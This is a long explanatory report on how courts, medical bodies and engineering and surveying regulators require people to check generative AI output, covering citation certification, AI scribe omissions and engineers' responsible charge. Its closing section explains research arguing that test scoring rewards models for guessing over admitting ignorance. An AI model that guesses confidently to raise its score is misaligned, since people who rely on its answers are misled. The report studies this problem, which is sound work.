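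The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, made an early proposal to regulate the use of generative AI. According to the text published by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, "including all citations and legal analysis". The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

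The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other states, has now adopted a similar rule. The court published its new rules on November 20, 2026, and the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules* page gives January 1, 2027, as the date when the local changes take effect. It is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. A Russian legal news agency gives a detailed account in РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). Filers must certify that a human has checked that:

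- every cited authority exists
- quotations and citations are accurate
- the cited decisions support the arguments in the document

So the rule requires filers to check that a source supports the point it is cited for, as well as that it exists. The court's September draft also covered legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The final rule also goes beyond AI errors by requiring that the case record support factual statements and by barring filers from using a document to cause delay or drive up costs. These requirements resemble Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, under which anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court already vouches for its legal and factual basis.

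The lawyers who opposed the Fifth Circuit's plan had a point, because courts can punish these errors without a special rule. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument and received an invented one. She did not check the quotations against any actual case. The court ordered her to pay $1,000 towards the other side's legal expenses and referred her to regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed. It said lawyers have a fundamental duty to confirm that the cases they cite exist "and stand for the propositions" for which they cite them.

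InternetUA reports that the Tenth Circuit's clerk accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing documents from people who hadn't. A certificate reminds filers of the duty just before they file and makes ignorance a weaker excuse. It doesn't make anyone better at judging whether a case supports an argument. This is a particular problem for people without a lawyer, who must sign the same certificate but may never have read a court decision.

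The new rule also adds penalties. According to РАПСИ, the court can refuse to consider an argument, strike the document from the record, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines or start disciplinary proceedings. The court can sanction the lawyer, the client or both, so a client could lose an appeal because of a citation that only the lawyer could have checked.

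Other courts' rules are less clear about whether lawyers must check that a cited decision supports their claim. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Florida Supreme Court's rule, as amended on May 28, 2026, requires lawyers to certify the "existence and accuracy" of all the legal authorities they cite. "Accuracy" could mean that the name, date and page number are right, or that the lawyer has described the decision correctly. Only the second meaning requires checking that the decision supports the claim. California's proposed rule on court filings uses the same two nouns and is ambiguous in the same way.

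In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges issued a requirement that filers independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Violations can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Including evidence matters because a lawyer can't check it in a legal database. If a tool prepares a timeline from a company's emails, for example, someone has to compare the timeline with the emails.

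The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from a federal trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. If they used generative AI, they must certify that a human checked the accuracy of any language it drafted, even if someone edited that language later. For citations, they only have to certify that the cases or other authorities are real.

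When a lawyer asks an AI tool for a suitable case but personally writes the sentence describing it, the certificate covers only the case's existence. The lawyer can misdescribe the case and still sign the certificate truthfully, though the misdescription may break Rule 11. If AI writes the sentence, the review for accuracy should catch the error.

| Court | Existence of authorities | Support for what the filing says |
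|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (proposal dropped in 2024) | Yes, in AI-generated text | Yes, through the review of legal analysis |
| Tenth Circuit (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes |
| Florida state courts | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "accuracy" |
| Connecticut state courts | Yes, for AI-produced citations | Depends on the meaning of "verify" |
| Colorado federal judge's order | Yes | Only where AI drafted the language |

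A duty to check that a case supports the claim it is cited for is also harder to enforce than a duty to check that the case exists. Lawyers often disagree about what a decision means, and a person's strained reading can look much like a misgrounded citation from an AI tool. Punishing every weak reading would discourage legitimate arguments, so judges will probably reserve sanctions for descriptions that nobody who had read the case could defend.

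Courts more often list what to check than explain why they expect errors. One exception is *In re* (2025), a general order from the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel. The judges write that generative AI platforms have returned false information when people used them instead of "traditional legal databases curated by human beings". That description fits a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases better than one who uses a publisher's legal database with generative AI built in, like the products the Stanford study tested. The order is from September 2025 but still refers to Google Bard, as does Fisher Phillips' sample policy.

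None of the listed checks would find a controlling decision that an AI tool had left out. Opinion 512, which is advisory, tells lawyers to correct that error, so it requires more than the binding rule does on omissions.

Certification also applies only to documents submitted to a court. For contracts and advice to clients, lawyers depend on their state's professional rules and on whichever bar opinion interprets them. In Mississippi, that opinion allows less review of legal tools. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, decided not to require a certificate.

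## What medical bodies tell clinicians

Medical bodies face a harder version of the bar associations' problem. A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in a database, but a doctor usually has only the patient and a memory of the consultation to check an AI scribe's draft note against. Medical bodies respond differently, by asking whether a tool works before anyone relies on it and by giving duties to the companies that build the tools and the hospitals that buy them. They still leave the doctor to catch any remaining errors.

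The documents differ in authority. State medical boards license and discipline doctors in the United States, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises them. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) binds nobody directly, but a board may follow it when deciding whether to discipline a doctor. *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, from Ahpra, the Australian regulator of health practitioners, explains how existing codes of conduct apply to AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) mainly for governments. It covers large multimodal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data.

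The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary association of US doctors, uses its policies largely for lobbying. It adopted its main AI principles in November 2024 and explains them in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. In June 2026 it added policies on insurers' tools and on software that supports clinical decisions, which it announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

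NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, has two sets of guidance on AI scribes. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations that want to adopt one. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes instructions for the staff who use them. It dates from spring 2026, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

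### The errors they expect

WHO explains most clearly why errors are hard to spot. It warns of inaccurate, incomplete, biased and false answers, and says false ones are "indistinguishable from factually accurate responses" because developers train models to produce "information that looks like facts". It also cites a study in which language models made up information 3% to 27% of the time when summarising a simple set of facts. Few policies give any such rate, though these figures come from models that are at least three years old.

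The AMA warns that AI tools can fabricate information, give outdated answers, and respond differently to the same facts from one day to the next. It adds that users may have "little reason to doubt" what they read. It also lists, among the risks for health organisations to manage, that users may not be able to readily verify an answer or its sources. Most company templates tell people to verify output but don't mention that they might be unable to.

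The guidance on scribes covers omissions more fully. NHS England lists "missing critical information" first among its examples of clinical hazards. It also warns that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Ahpra's *Case studies* mention missing information alongside hallucinations and added diagnoses. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, gives the most concrete examples. Its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) states that scribes can "omit or add steps in treatment plans" and can confuse "medication" with "mediation".

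WHO's guidance is weaker on clinical notes. Its table of uses and risks lists incomplete answers and automation bias under diagnosis. For clerical tasks, which include drafting notes after a visit, it lists only inaccuracies, errors and answers that vary with the prompt. But the next doctor may base a diagnosis on those notes, so the risks listed under diagnosis can apply to them too.

### Validating a tool and checking its output

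Much of the medical guidance borrows from medical device regulation. A device maker has to say what its product is for, provide evidence that it works for that purpose and watch for problems after selling it. AI was already common in devices before ChatGPT. The AMA counted 882 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by May 2024, mostly for radiology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) puts the number above 1,400 by the end of 2025. Many of these devices do one defined task, such as measuring a structure on a scan, so researchers can test them on large numbers of scans with known answers.

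The AMA wants similar evidence for AI tools in general. It says developers should disclose how clinical experts validated a tool in the population and setting where doctors will use it, what they did to reduce hallucinations, and how they will detect drift, meaning a change in performance over time. Ahpra goes further and asks the practitioner or organisation to test every tool before using it on patients. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) warns that a software update may change what a tool does without clinicians being notified, so a test before purchase isn't enough.

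Validation estimates how often a tool goes wrong, but a doctor has to check each output to find out whether it is wrong. Suppose a hospital tests an AI scribe and finds that 1% of its notes leave out something important. Over 50,000 consultations, the hospital should expect about 500 such notes, and it can identify them only if somebody compares each note with what happened in the consultation.

If an AI scribe made twice as many mistakes with patients who have a strong regional accent, a doctor who checks notes one at a time and sees only a few of those patients would probably never notice. NHS England warns about accents, dialects and speech disorders, and tells organisations to confirm that a product works for patients and staff with different accents. A hospital can do this by comparing hundreds of notes.

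NHS England's guidance on information governance distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Statistical accuracy is how often an AI tool produces a correct output. Data protection law requires each person's data to be correct, and an AI scribe that is right 99% of the time can still leave a patient with an incorrect record. NHS England therefore requires organisations to review a tool's statistical accuracy and users to check every note.

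NHS England is stricter than the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, which lets testing and good experience justify less review. NHS England doesn't let staff review less, even when a scribe has passed every test. Ahpra similarly writes that approval from the device regulator doesn't change a practitioner's duty to apply human judgement.

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends partly on how easily a person can check its output. According to NHS England, a product that only produces transcripts that are "easily verified by qualified users" is probably not a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. Any processing that makes output harder for the user to verify counts in favour of device status. This rule is sensible, because a doctor can compare a transcript with a recording line by line, but checking a summary requires a judgement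 about what mattered.

In Australia, Ahpra describes scribes as usually general-purpose tools that fall outside device regulation. A scribe can count as a device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment nobody mentioned, but not if it only summarises. The same product could therefore be a device in England but not in Australia. For scribes that aren't devices, the Australian Department of Health (2026) lists the knowledge and skills of clinicians and patients among the key ways to reduce risk.

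NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers and requires them to hold at least Class 1 medical device registration, the lowest-risk category. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a hospital that chooses a scribe from the list still has to judge the supplier's evidence.

NHS England also asks organisations to audit clinical documentation and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Comparing drafts with recordings gives the scribe's error rate, and comparing signed notes with recordings gives the error rate after doctors' review. A hospital that did both could calculate the share of errors its doctors catch. If 40 of 1,000 drafts left out a medication change and 10 of the signed notes still did, the doctors caught 75% of the omissions. NHS England suggests monitoring error reports, usage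 and differences between reported and observed performance. It doesn't suggest measuring how many errors doctors catch, although its system depends on doctors catching them.

### Duties for developers, hospitals and doctors

WHO describes AI in health care as a chain of decisions. A developer trains a general model, a provider builds a health product with it, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses the product. An early mistake can affect everyone later in the chain, so WHO makes recommendations for each stage.

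The AMA wants liability to rest with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It says developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment should accept liability when those systems fail. If a hospital forces doctors to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA says the hospital should be liable. It also opposes payment for any system whose contract stops people from disclosing its flaws.

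These proposals would do little to help a doctor whose AI scribe makes mistakes. The AMA's rule is for developers of autonomous diagnostic systems, so it wouldn't apply to a scribe that drafts notes for a physician to review. The physician's review is part of the reason the scribe isn't autonomous, and it also leaves much of the responsibility with the physician.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) asks hospitals to train doctors, give them performance reports on each tool and regularly review whether the tools work. It wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit. However, the FSMB acknowledges that state boards have authority over doctors and not over technology. If a doctor signs a bad note, a board can discipline the doctor but not the hospital that never supplied a performance report.

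The wording on the doctor's own role is much firmer:

- The AMA's policy is that AI tools cannot create records for a physician "without that physician's consent and final review".
- The FSMB calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and writes that physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur".
- NHS England makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. Its sample line for the end of a letter tells the reader that a professional "who takes responsibility for the content" has checked it.
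- Ahpra makes the practitioner responsible for "checking the accuracy and relevance of records" that a scribe creates.

In *Lost in ‘transcription’*, written for MDA National, which insures Australian doctors, McDonald (2026) explains that once an AI scribe's notes are in the patient's record, the clinician counts as having reviewed and approved them. A doctor who pastes in a draft without reading it therefore counts as having approved it, so the entry shows who is responsible for the note but is poor evidence that anyone checked it.

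The FSMB says a doctor who follows a tool's treatment recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so, and one who departs from it should document why. Even when the tool is a "black box", with workings too complex for a person to follow, the doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. Having to give a reason makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, though a doctor can also invent a reason afterwards.

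Unlike company templates, the AMA also addresses whether the reviewer knows the subject. For clinical decisions, it defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This excludes doctors who use an AI tool to work outside their competence, where some may want one most.

### A medication change missing from the note

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about knee pain. While the doctor examines the knee, she mentions that she stopped taking her blood thinner two weeks ago because she was bruising easily. The AI scribe's draft accurately describes the pain, the examination and a referral to a physiotherapist, but leaves out what she said about the blood thinner. Her medication list still includes the drug, so the next doctor to open the record will assume she still takes it.

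The FSMB says physicians must review AI-made records to ensure that "the data captured is accurate", but everything this scribe captured is accurate. The AMA warns of incomplete answers but attributes them to limits in the training data, whereas this scribe had the information and left it out. A doctor who remembered the remark could still catch the omission during the AMA's "final review", but the policy includes no instruction to look for omissions.

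NHS England anticipates the error and requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use, and a hazard log, which lists the ways it could harm patients. It also suggests asking the supplier for evidence of how often the scribe omits information. Staff must then check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" and correct inaccuracies before adding it to the record. Because the instructions to staff refer to accuracy, a hurried doctor may not realise that they include checking for omissions.

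The Australian commission comes closest to describing the right check. It tells clinicians to look for "over-summarisation and missing information", ideally as the consultation ends, when the doctor's memory is fresh and the patient may still be in the room. The commission doesn't suggest it, but the doctor could also read the list of medicines to the patient and ask whether it is right. That would catch a missing medicine even if the doctor hadn't noticed the patient mention it.

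| Body | Warning about omissions | Check for a drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | Incomplete answers, which it links to training data | Physician's final review |
| FSMB | None in its passage on medical records | Physician reviews the accuracy of captured data |
| WHO | For diagnosis, but not for drafted notes | None in its table of risks |
| NHS England | "Missing critical information" | Organisation keeps a hazard log and audits records; user checks every note |
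| Ahpra | Missing information | Practitioner checks accuracy and relevance |
| Australian commission | Missing information and treatment steps | Clinician looks for missing information, ideally as the consultation ends |

A recording would show what the patient said, but it may not be kept for long. NHS England says organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as "accurate and adequate". There are good privacy reasons for this, since a recording can contain far more about a patient than her doctor needs to keep. But if the doctor signs without noticing the omission, deletion removes the best evidence of it. NHS England allows organisations to keep recordings for longer to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy, and the audits described above depend on that exception.

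The patient is the final person who might notice the omission. She has a legal right to ask for incomplete data to be corrected, and she may receive a letter about the appointment. But the letter is about her knee, so she has little reason to check it for her blood thinner.

### Whether clinicians can be the safety check

Critics object that medical guidance relies on clinicians to catch errors without showing that they can. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, write that "it has been assumed" that clinicians will serve as the safety check. They question this assumption because doctors tend to consult AI about complex or unfamiliar problems, where their own judgement is least reliable, and because decades of research have found that people supervise automated systems poorly over long periods.

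Hunton and colleagues also describe how a confident answer can remove the unease that would normally make a doctor look further. A colleague might look doubtful or ask a follow-up question, but an AI tool rarely challenges the doctor's reasoning. Tiredness and a heavy workload make errors even harder to notice.

Many experts recommend human oversight, but their recommendations are weak evidence that it works. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, selected 21 sources from 2,051 records. Human oversight was among the remedies these sources named most often, but 16 of the 21 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. The other five mainly evaluated AI systems, and none set out to measure how many errors clinicians find.

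The AMA has pointed out that a review can be nearly meaningless. It cites ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna used software to deny 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each claim. In June 2026, the AMA called for regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use, including after significant changes to a model. Hasty review is also a concern when a doctor has 25 draft notes to sign at the end of a day, although a doctor usually has less reason than an insurer to rush.

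WHO, NHS England and the Australian commission all warn of automation bias, but the commission's main remedy is to tell clinicians to "always critically evaluate" output, which is what automation bias makes difficult. The Health Professional Councils Authority, a regulator in New South Wales, gives more practical advice in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*. It asks clinicians whether they have considered how long the review will take, and suggests that they may need to change their workflow. At two minutes per note, reviewing 25 notes takes 50 minutes, which a clinic won't have if it has already filled the time saved with extra appointments.

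Defenders of the guidance reply that responsibility has to rest with someone who knows the patient. Insight's *Medical bodies urge caution in new guidance on use of AI scribes* quotes the Australian general practitioners' college on the value of a doctor "who knows you, and your health history". Elnaeem makes a related legal point that named people are accountable for ultrasound reports, and no current framework transfers any of that accountability to software. A practical argument is that the scribe's manufacturer can't know why this patient was prescribed a blood thinner or what might happen now that she has stopped, while her doctor may notice at once that the note doesn't mention it.

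This reply is most convincing for scribes, because the doctor took part in the conversation and has some independent knowledge of it. Hunton and colleagues focus mainly on tools that support clinical decisions, and a doctor who asks one about an unfamiliar disease has no such advantage. Even for scribes, the reply justifies making the doctor accountable, but it doesn't show that the doctor will find the error. A hospital that holds doctors responsible for their notes can also measure how many omissions they miss.

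*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) asked the AMA to recommend a second check, in which hospital doctors would meet regularly, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Such meetings could reveal patterns that no single doctor would see. They would probably miss the blood thinner, since a scribe's note isn't a recommendation. They would also become hard to run as AI spreads, because they could soon have to cover most of the hospital's patients. The AMA's announcement of its June policies doesn't mention the proposal.

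## What engineering and surveying bodies tell their members

An engineer can often recalculate a result without the tool that produced it, but a doctor usually can't do the same with an AI scribe's draft. Engineering also has older rules about software, such as Florida's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), which makes engineers responsible for the results of any program they use. Most engineering bodies now apply the same idea to AI. They state clearly who is responsible for an error, but few describe which errors to expect.

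In its 2024 *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like "any other software tool" and concludes that its existing rules are adequate. The board says licensees should review AI output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles.

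### Responsible charge

In the United States, an engineer may put a professional seal on a design only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines this as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work", a definition taken from a model law by NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. The engineer must take part from conception to completion and make the engineering decisions, personally or through people they supervise. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count.

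This is stricter than the "final review" that the American Medical Association asks of doctors. It also makes errors easier to catch, because an engineer who chose the loads, materials and layout already has a rough idea of what the answer should be.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) extends responsible charge to the use of AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Licensees must oversee all the data that goes into the tool and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This stops engineers from using AI to work beyond their competence. But an engineer who can repeat a calculation may not do so, and although the board separately tells licensees to "regularly review and validate" output, it doesn't explain how.

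The requirement is also hard to apply to optimisation. If a tool compares 10,000 layouts for a roof truss and picks the lightest, an engineer can't repeat the search by hand but can check that the chosen truss is strong enough. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, accepts this kind of check. Its examples of appropriate use include an AI-optimised structure that an engineer verifies manually against building codes.

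In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement on AI that tells licensees to perform "independent checks" before they use AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent the statement to its licensees in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, but noted that Idaho had not made it law.

### The ethics case

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. NSPE's *PE Matters* (September 2025) announced five new cases, including Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

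The case concerns Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer who is technically strong but less confident as a writer. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A has observed for over a year.

For the report, Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program and got a draft after a few prompts. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording didn't match existing text. For the plans, Engineer A used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to them. They gave its output only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. They did not tell the client about either use of AI.

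The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied with it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required, so the client told Engineer A to revise them.

The board answered three questions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A had reviewed it thoroughly, but had shared the client's information without permission and left out technical citations.
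- Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge, which was.
- Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The board repeats NSPE's rule that reviewing finished documents is not enough for responsible charge, yet it accepts the report largely because Engineer A reviewed the draft carefully. Engineer A gave the tool the client's information in both tasks, and the main difference was how well Engineer A reviewed the output. A reader could fairly conclude that a sufficiently careful review of a finished AI design is enough, which contradicts the rule.

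The board also compares AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets constraints, challenges recommendations and makes sure they understand the result. This is sensible advice about giving instructions but a weaker guide to catching errors, because supervisors gradually learn what their intern tends to get wrong, and Engineer A had no experience with the drafting tool.

The two faults in the plans also need different checks. An engineer can find misaligned dimensions by working through the drawings. To find the missing safety features, Engineer A would have had to go through the local regulations and look for each required feature in the plans. The board criticises the lack of a "comprehensive verification process" but doesn't describe this check.

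The case is also not evidence that thorough review works. In the board's account, the carefully reviewed report contained no inaccuracies and the hastily reviewed plans contained several, but the link between careful review and accuracy may be weaker in real work.

### How engineers check ordinary software

The board has dealt with new technology before. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-assisted drafting. In Case 98-3, it considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting people who had never designed a highway do so by clicking a mouse. The board decided that an engineer with no experience designing facilities could not ethically offer that service by relying on the disc.

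*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), an advisory from British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, quotes an earlier guide's routine for checking software. Engineers should periodically run a program on a calculation with a known answer, such as a textbook exercise or confirmed past work, or compare its result with a hand calculation. They should also record who did the test, when, and what they had to correct. The regulator's Ontario counterpart has adopted the advisory.

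Take a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load tries to bend the beam, is

M = wL² / 8

where w is the load per metre and L is the span. For a 6-metre beam carrying 10 kilonewtons per metre, M is 45 kilonewton-metres. If a program gives 45, an engineer has good reason to trust it on a 7-metre beam too, because it will apply the same formula.

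This routine assumes that a faulty program is wrong in the same way every time, so a test can expose the fault. Other errors come from the people who enter the data or set up the model, and a separate hand calculation can expose those.

Even with ordinary software, people skip the checks or choose the wrong ones. CROSS, a voluntary reporting scheme for structural safety, has collected examples. *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports*, from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), describes a recurring calculation error that a building control officer spotted and investigators later traced to a flaw in design software. In another report, several columns of an eight-storey building were missing from drawings generated from a 3D model, and nobody noticed before construction.

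The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a slab that cracked because it had less than half the reinforcement it needed. Nobody had checked the computer model or done a basic hand calculation. More recently, CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) reported a program with wrong data for one steel section. A test beam with any other section would not have revealed the error.

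### What carries over to a language model

The hand calculation carries over best to language models, because it doesn't depend on how the tool reached its answer. If the bending moment should be 45, an engineer can reject an answer of 54 whether it came from a faulty program or a language model.

Testing on problems with known answers is less reliable for language models than for conventional programs. A conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again until someone changes the program or its settings. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so a tool that gets a problem wrong one time in 20 will still pass a single test 95% of the time. Engineers therefore have to repeat the test and measure an error rate. Unpublished calculations from a firm's past projects would make better tests than textbook exercises, because the textbook answers may be in the model's training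 data.

Passing a test on one task is also weaker evidence about other tasks for a language model than for a conventional program. A program that calculates a 6-metre beam correctly uses the same formula for a 7-metre one, but a language model that handles beams well may still misread a table in a building code.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC lists "lack of repeatability" among the risks of AI, but its two categories, static and dynamic AI, don't fit language models well. It defines static AI as a locked system that always gives the same output for the same input. Dynamic AI keeps learning, so its outputs may need validation with each use. A typical chatbot's model stays fixed between updates but can give different answers to the same question. An engineer who knows the vendor has locked the model might classify it as static and skip the repeated validation it needs.

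A requirement to understand how the tool works is much harder to apply to AI. Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells members not to rely on AI for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" behind the output. A strict reading would rule out language models for most structural design. A model can write out its calculation, but it may not have reached its answer by those steps. The steps are still useful because an engineer can check each formula and number against a published standard. However, this only checks the output and doesn't require understanding the model.

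PEGNL requires its members to test AI tools on problems with known answers, check how sensitive the results are to changes in the input, and look for unusual cases where the tool fails. It acknowledges that full verification "may not be practical" for most tools built on language models, and asks for more human review in those cases.

This makes the reviewer more important when there is less evidence about the tool. PEGNL lists automation bias as a risk but doesn't discuss how many errors a reviewer would catch. It also lets engineers verify output with "traditional methods or professional judgment". Recalculating a beam is an independent check, but a reviewer who only judges whether a figure looks reasonable could easily miss a 10% error.

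Another approach is to let the language model operate a conventional program. *Toward Responsible AI in High-Stakes Domains* describes a dataset built by connecting ChatGPT to numerical solvers such as OpenSees, which calculates how structures behave under load. The researchers compared results for four reinforced concrete frames with those from ETABS, an established commercial program. Engineers can validate the solver in the traditional way, but they still have to check the model's inputs, because even a perfect solver will produce a wrong design if the model enters the wrong load or leaves out a column.

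### How few documents name the errors

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot be accountable or replace an engineer's judgement. It names no types of error or methods of checking. ACEC's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), written for engineering firms, warn that AI may "invent facts and sources" and say that human review "may reduce or eliminate" published mistakes.

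| Body | Forms of error named | Check |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | None | None |
| North Carolina board | None | Review output; be able to reproduce it without AI |
| Texas board | None, but output should be complete and accurate | Licensee's review |
| NCEES statement | Bias | Independent checks before use |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Hallucination, lack of repeatability, bias | Test cases; a second professional reviews high-risk work |
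| PEGNL | Fabricated data, inaccuracy, bias, failure in unusual cases | Known problems; independent review |

The short documents are defensible because an engineer who seals a design is responsible for every error in it, whatever the cause. A licensing board therefore doesn't need to list the ways AI tools fail, and such a list may soon be out of date. But engineers who learned to check ordinary software will look for bad inputs and faulty models, and may not think to check whether an AI tool has invented or omitted a clause of a building code.

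### The surveyors' standard

The surveyors' institution, RICS, is much more specific about procedure. Under the standard by Pullinger and Rowlands, a surveyor who uses AI output that materially affects a service must decide in writing whether the output is reliable. The decision must cover any assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could lessen those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility. If the output isn't fit for use, the client must be told so in writing.

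In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, Sawhney, Storey and Bagust give the example of an AI lease summary that might miss how an unusual break clause, which lets a party end the lease early, affects the client. They expect the surveyor to identify such omissions. The surveyor would have to read the lease to do so reliably, but the written decision doesn't have to record whether anyone did. A surveyor could list sensible concerns about the summary without opening the lease.

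For automated or high-volume work, firms must check random dip-samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for the outputs they never read. Random selection matters because staff who choose their own samples may pick easy cases or ones that already look suspicious. Pullinger and Rowlands don't specify a sample size, how often to check, or what a firm should do when it finds an error.

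Firms must also keep a risk register that covers erroneous output and bias. For each risk, the register must give the likelihood, the probable impact, a plan for managing it and a rating such as red, amber or green. The people who make decisions about the firm's AI must update it at least every quarter. The likelihood entry is closer to a failure rate than what most professional guidance requires, although a firm can enter "low" without measuring how often the tool fails.

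The standard requires firms buying AI tools to ask suppliers in writing about training data, environmental impact, legal compliance and liability, and to record any missing answers as risks. It doesn't require them to ask about the product's error rate. Firms must also record how far the tool has been tested for its purpose, but the standard sets no minimum amount of testing.

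## Tests and audits of how often, and how, models fail

Policies that explain why AI tools make mistakes, such as those from the ABA's ethics committee and Panasonic Connect, tend to attribute the mistakes to the training data. If bad data were the main cause, vendors could fix most errors by cleaning it.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from plausible false ones. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, they show that

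rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from false ones

A model can learn to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but it can learn a birthday, which follows no pattern, only if that birthday appears often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The same reasoning suggests that a model will rarely misstate a landmark judgment that thousands of documents discuss, but may well misstate a minor ruling.

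The proof doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of how a chatbot writes, but a poor explanation of why it invents things. Bad data is one of several causes, because models repeat mistakes in their training text. Fabrication is not inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything.

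Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a case name has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that guesses scores higher.

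They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

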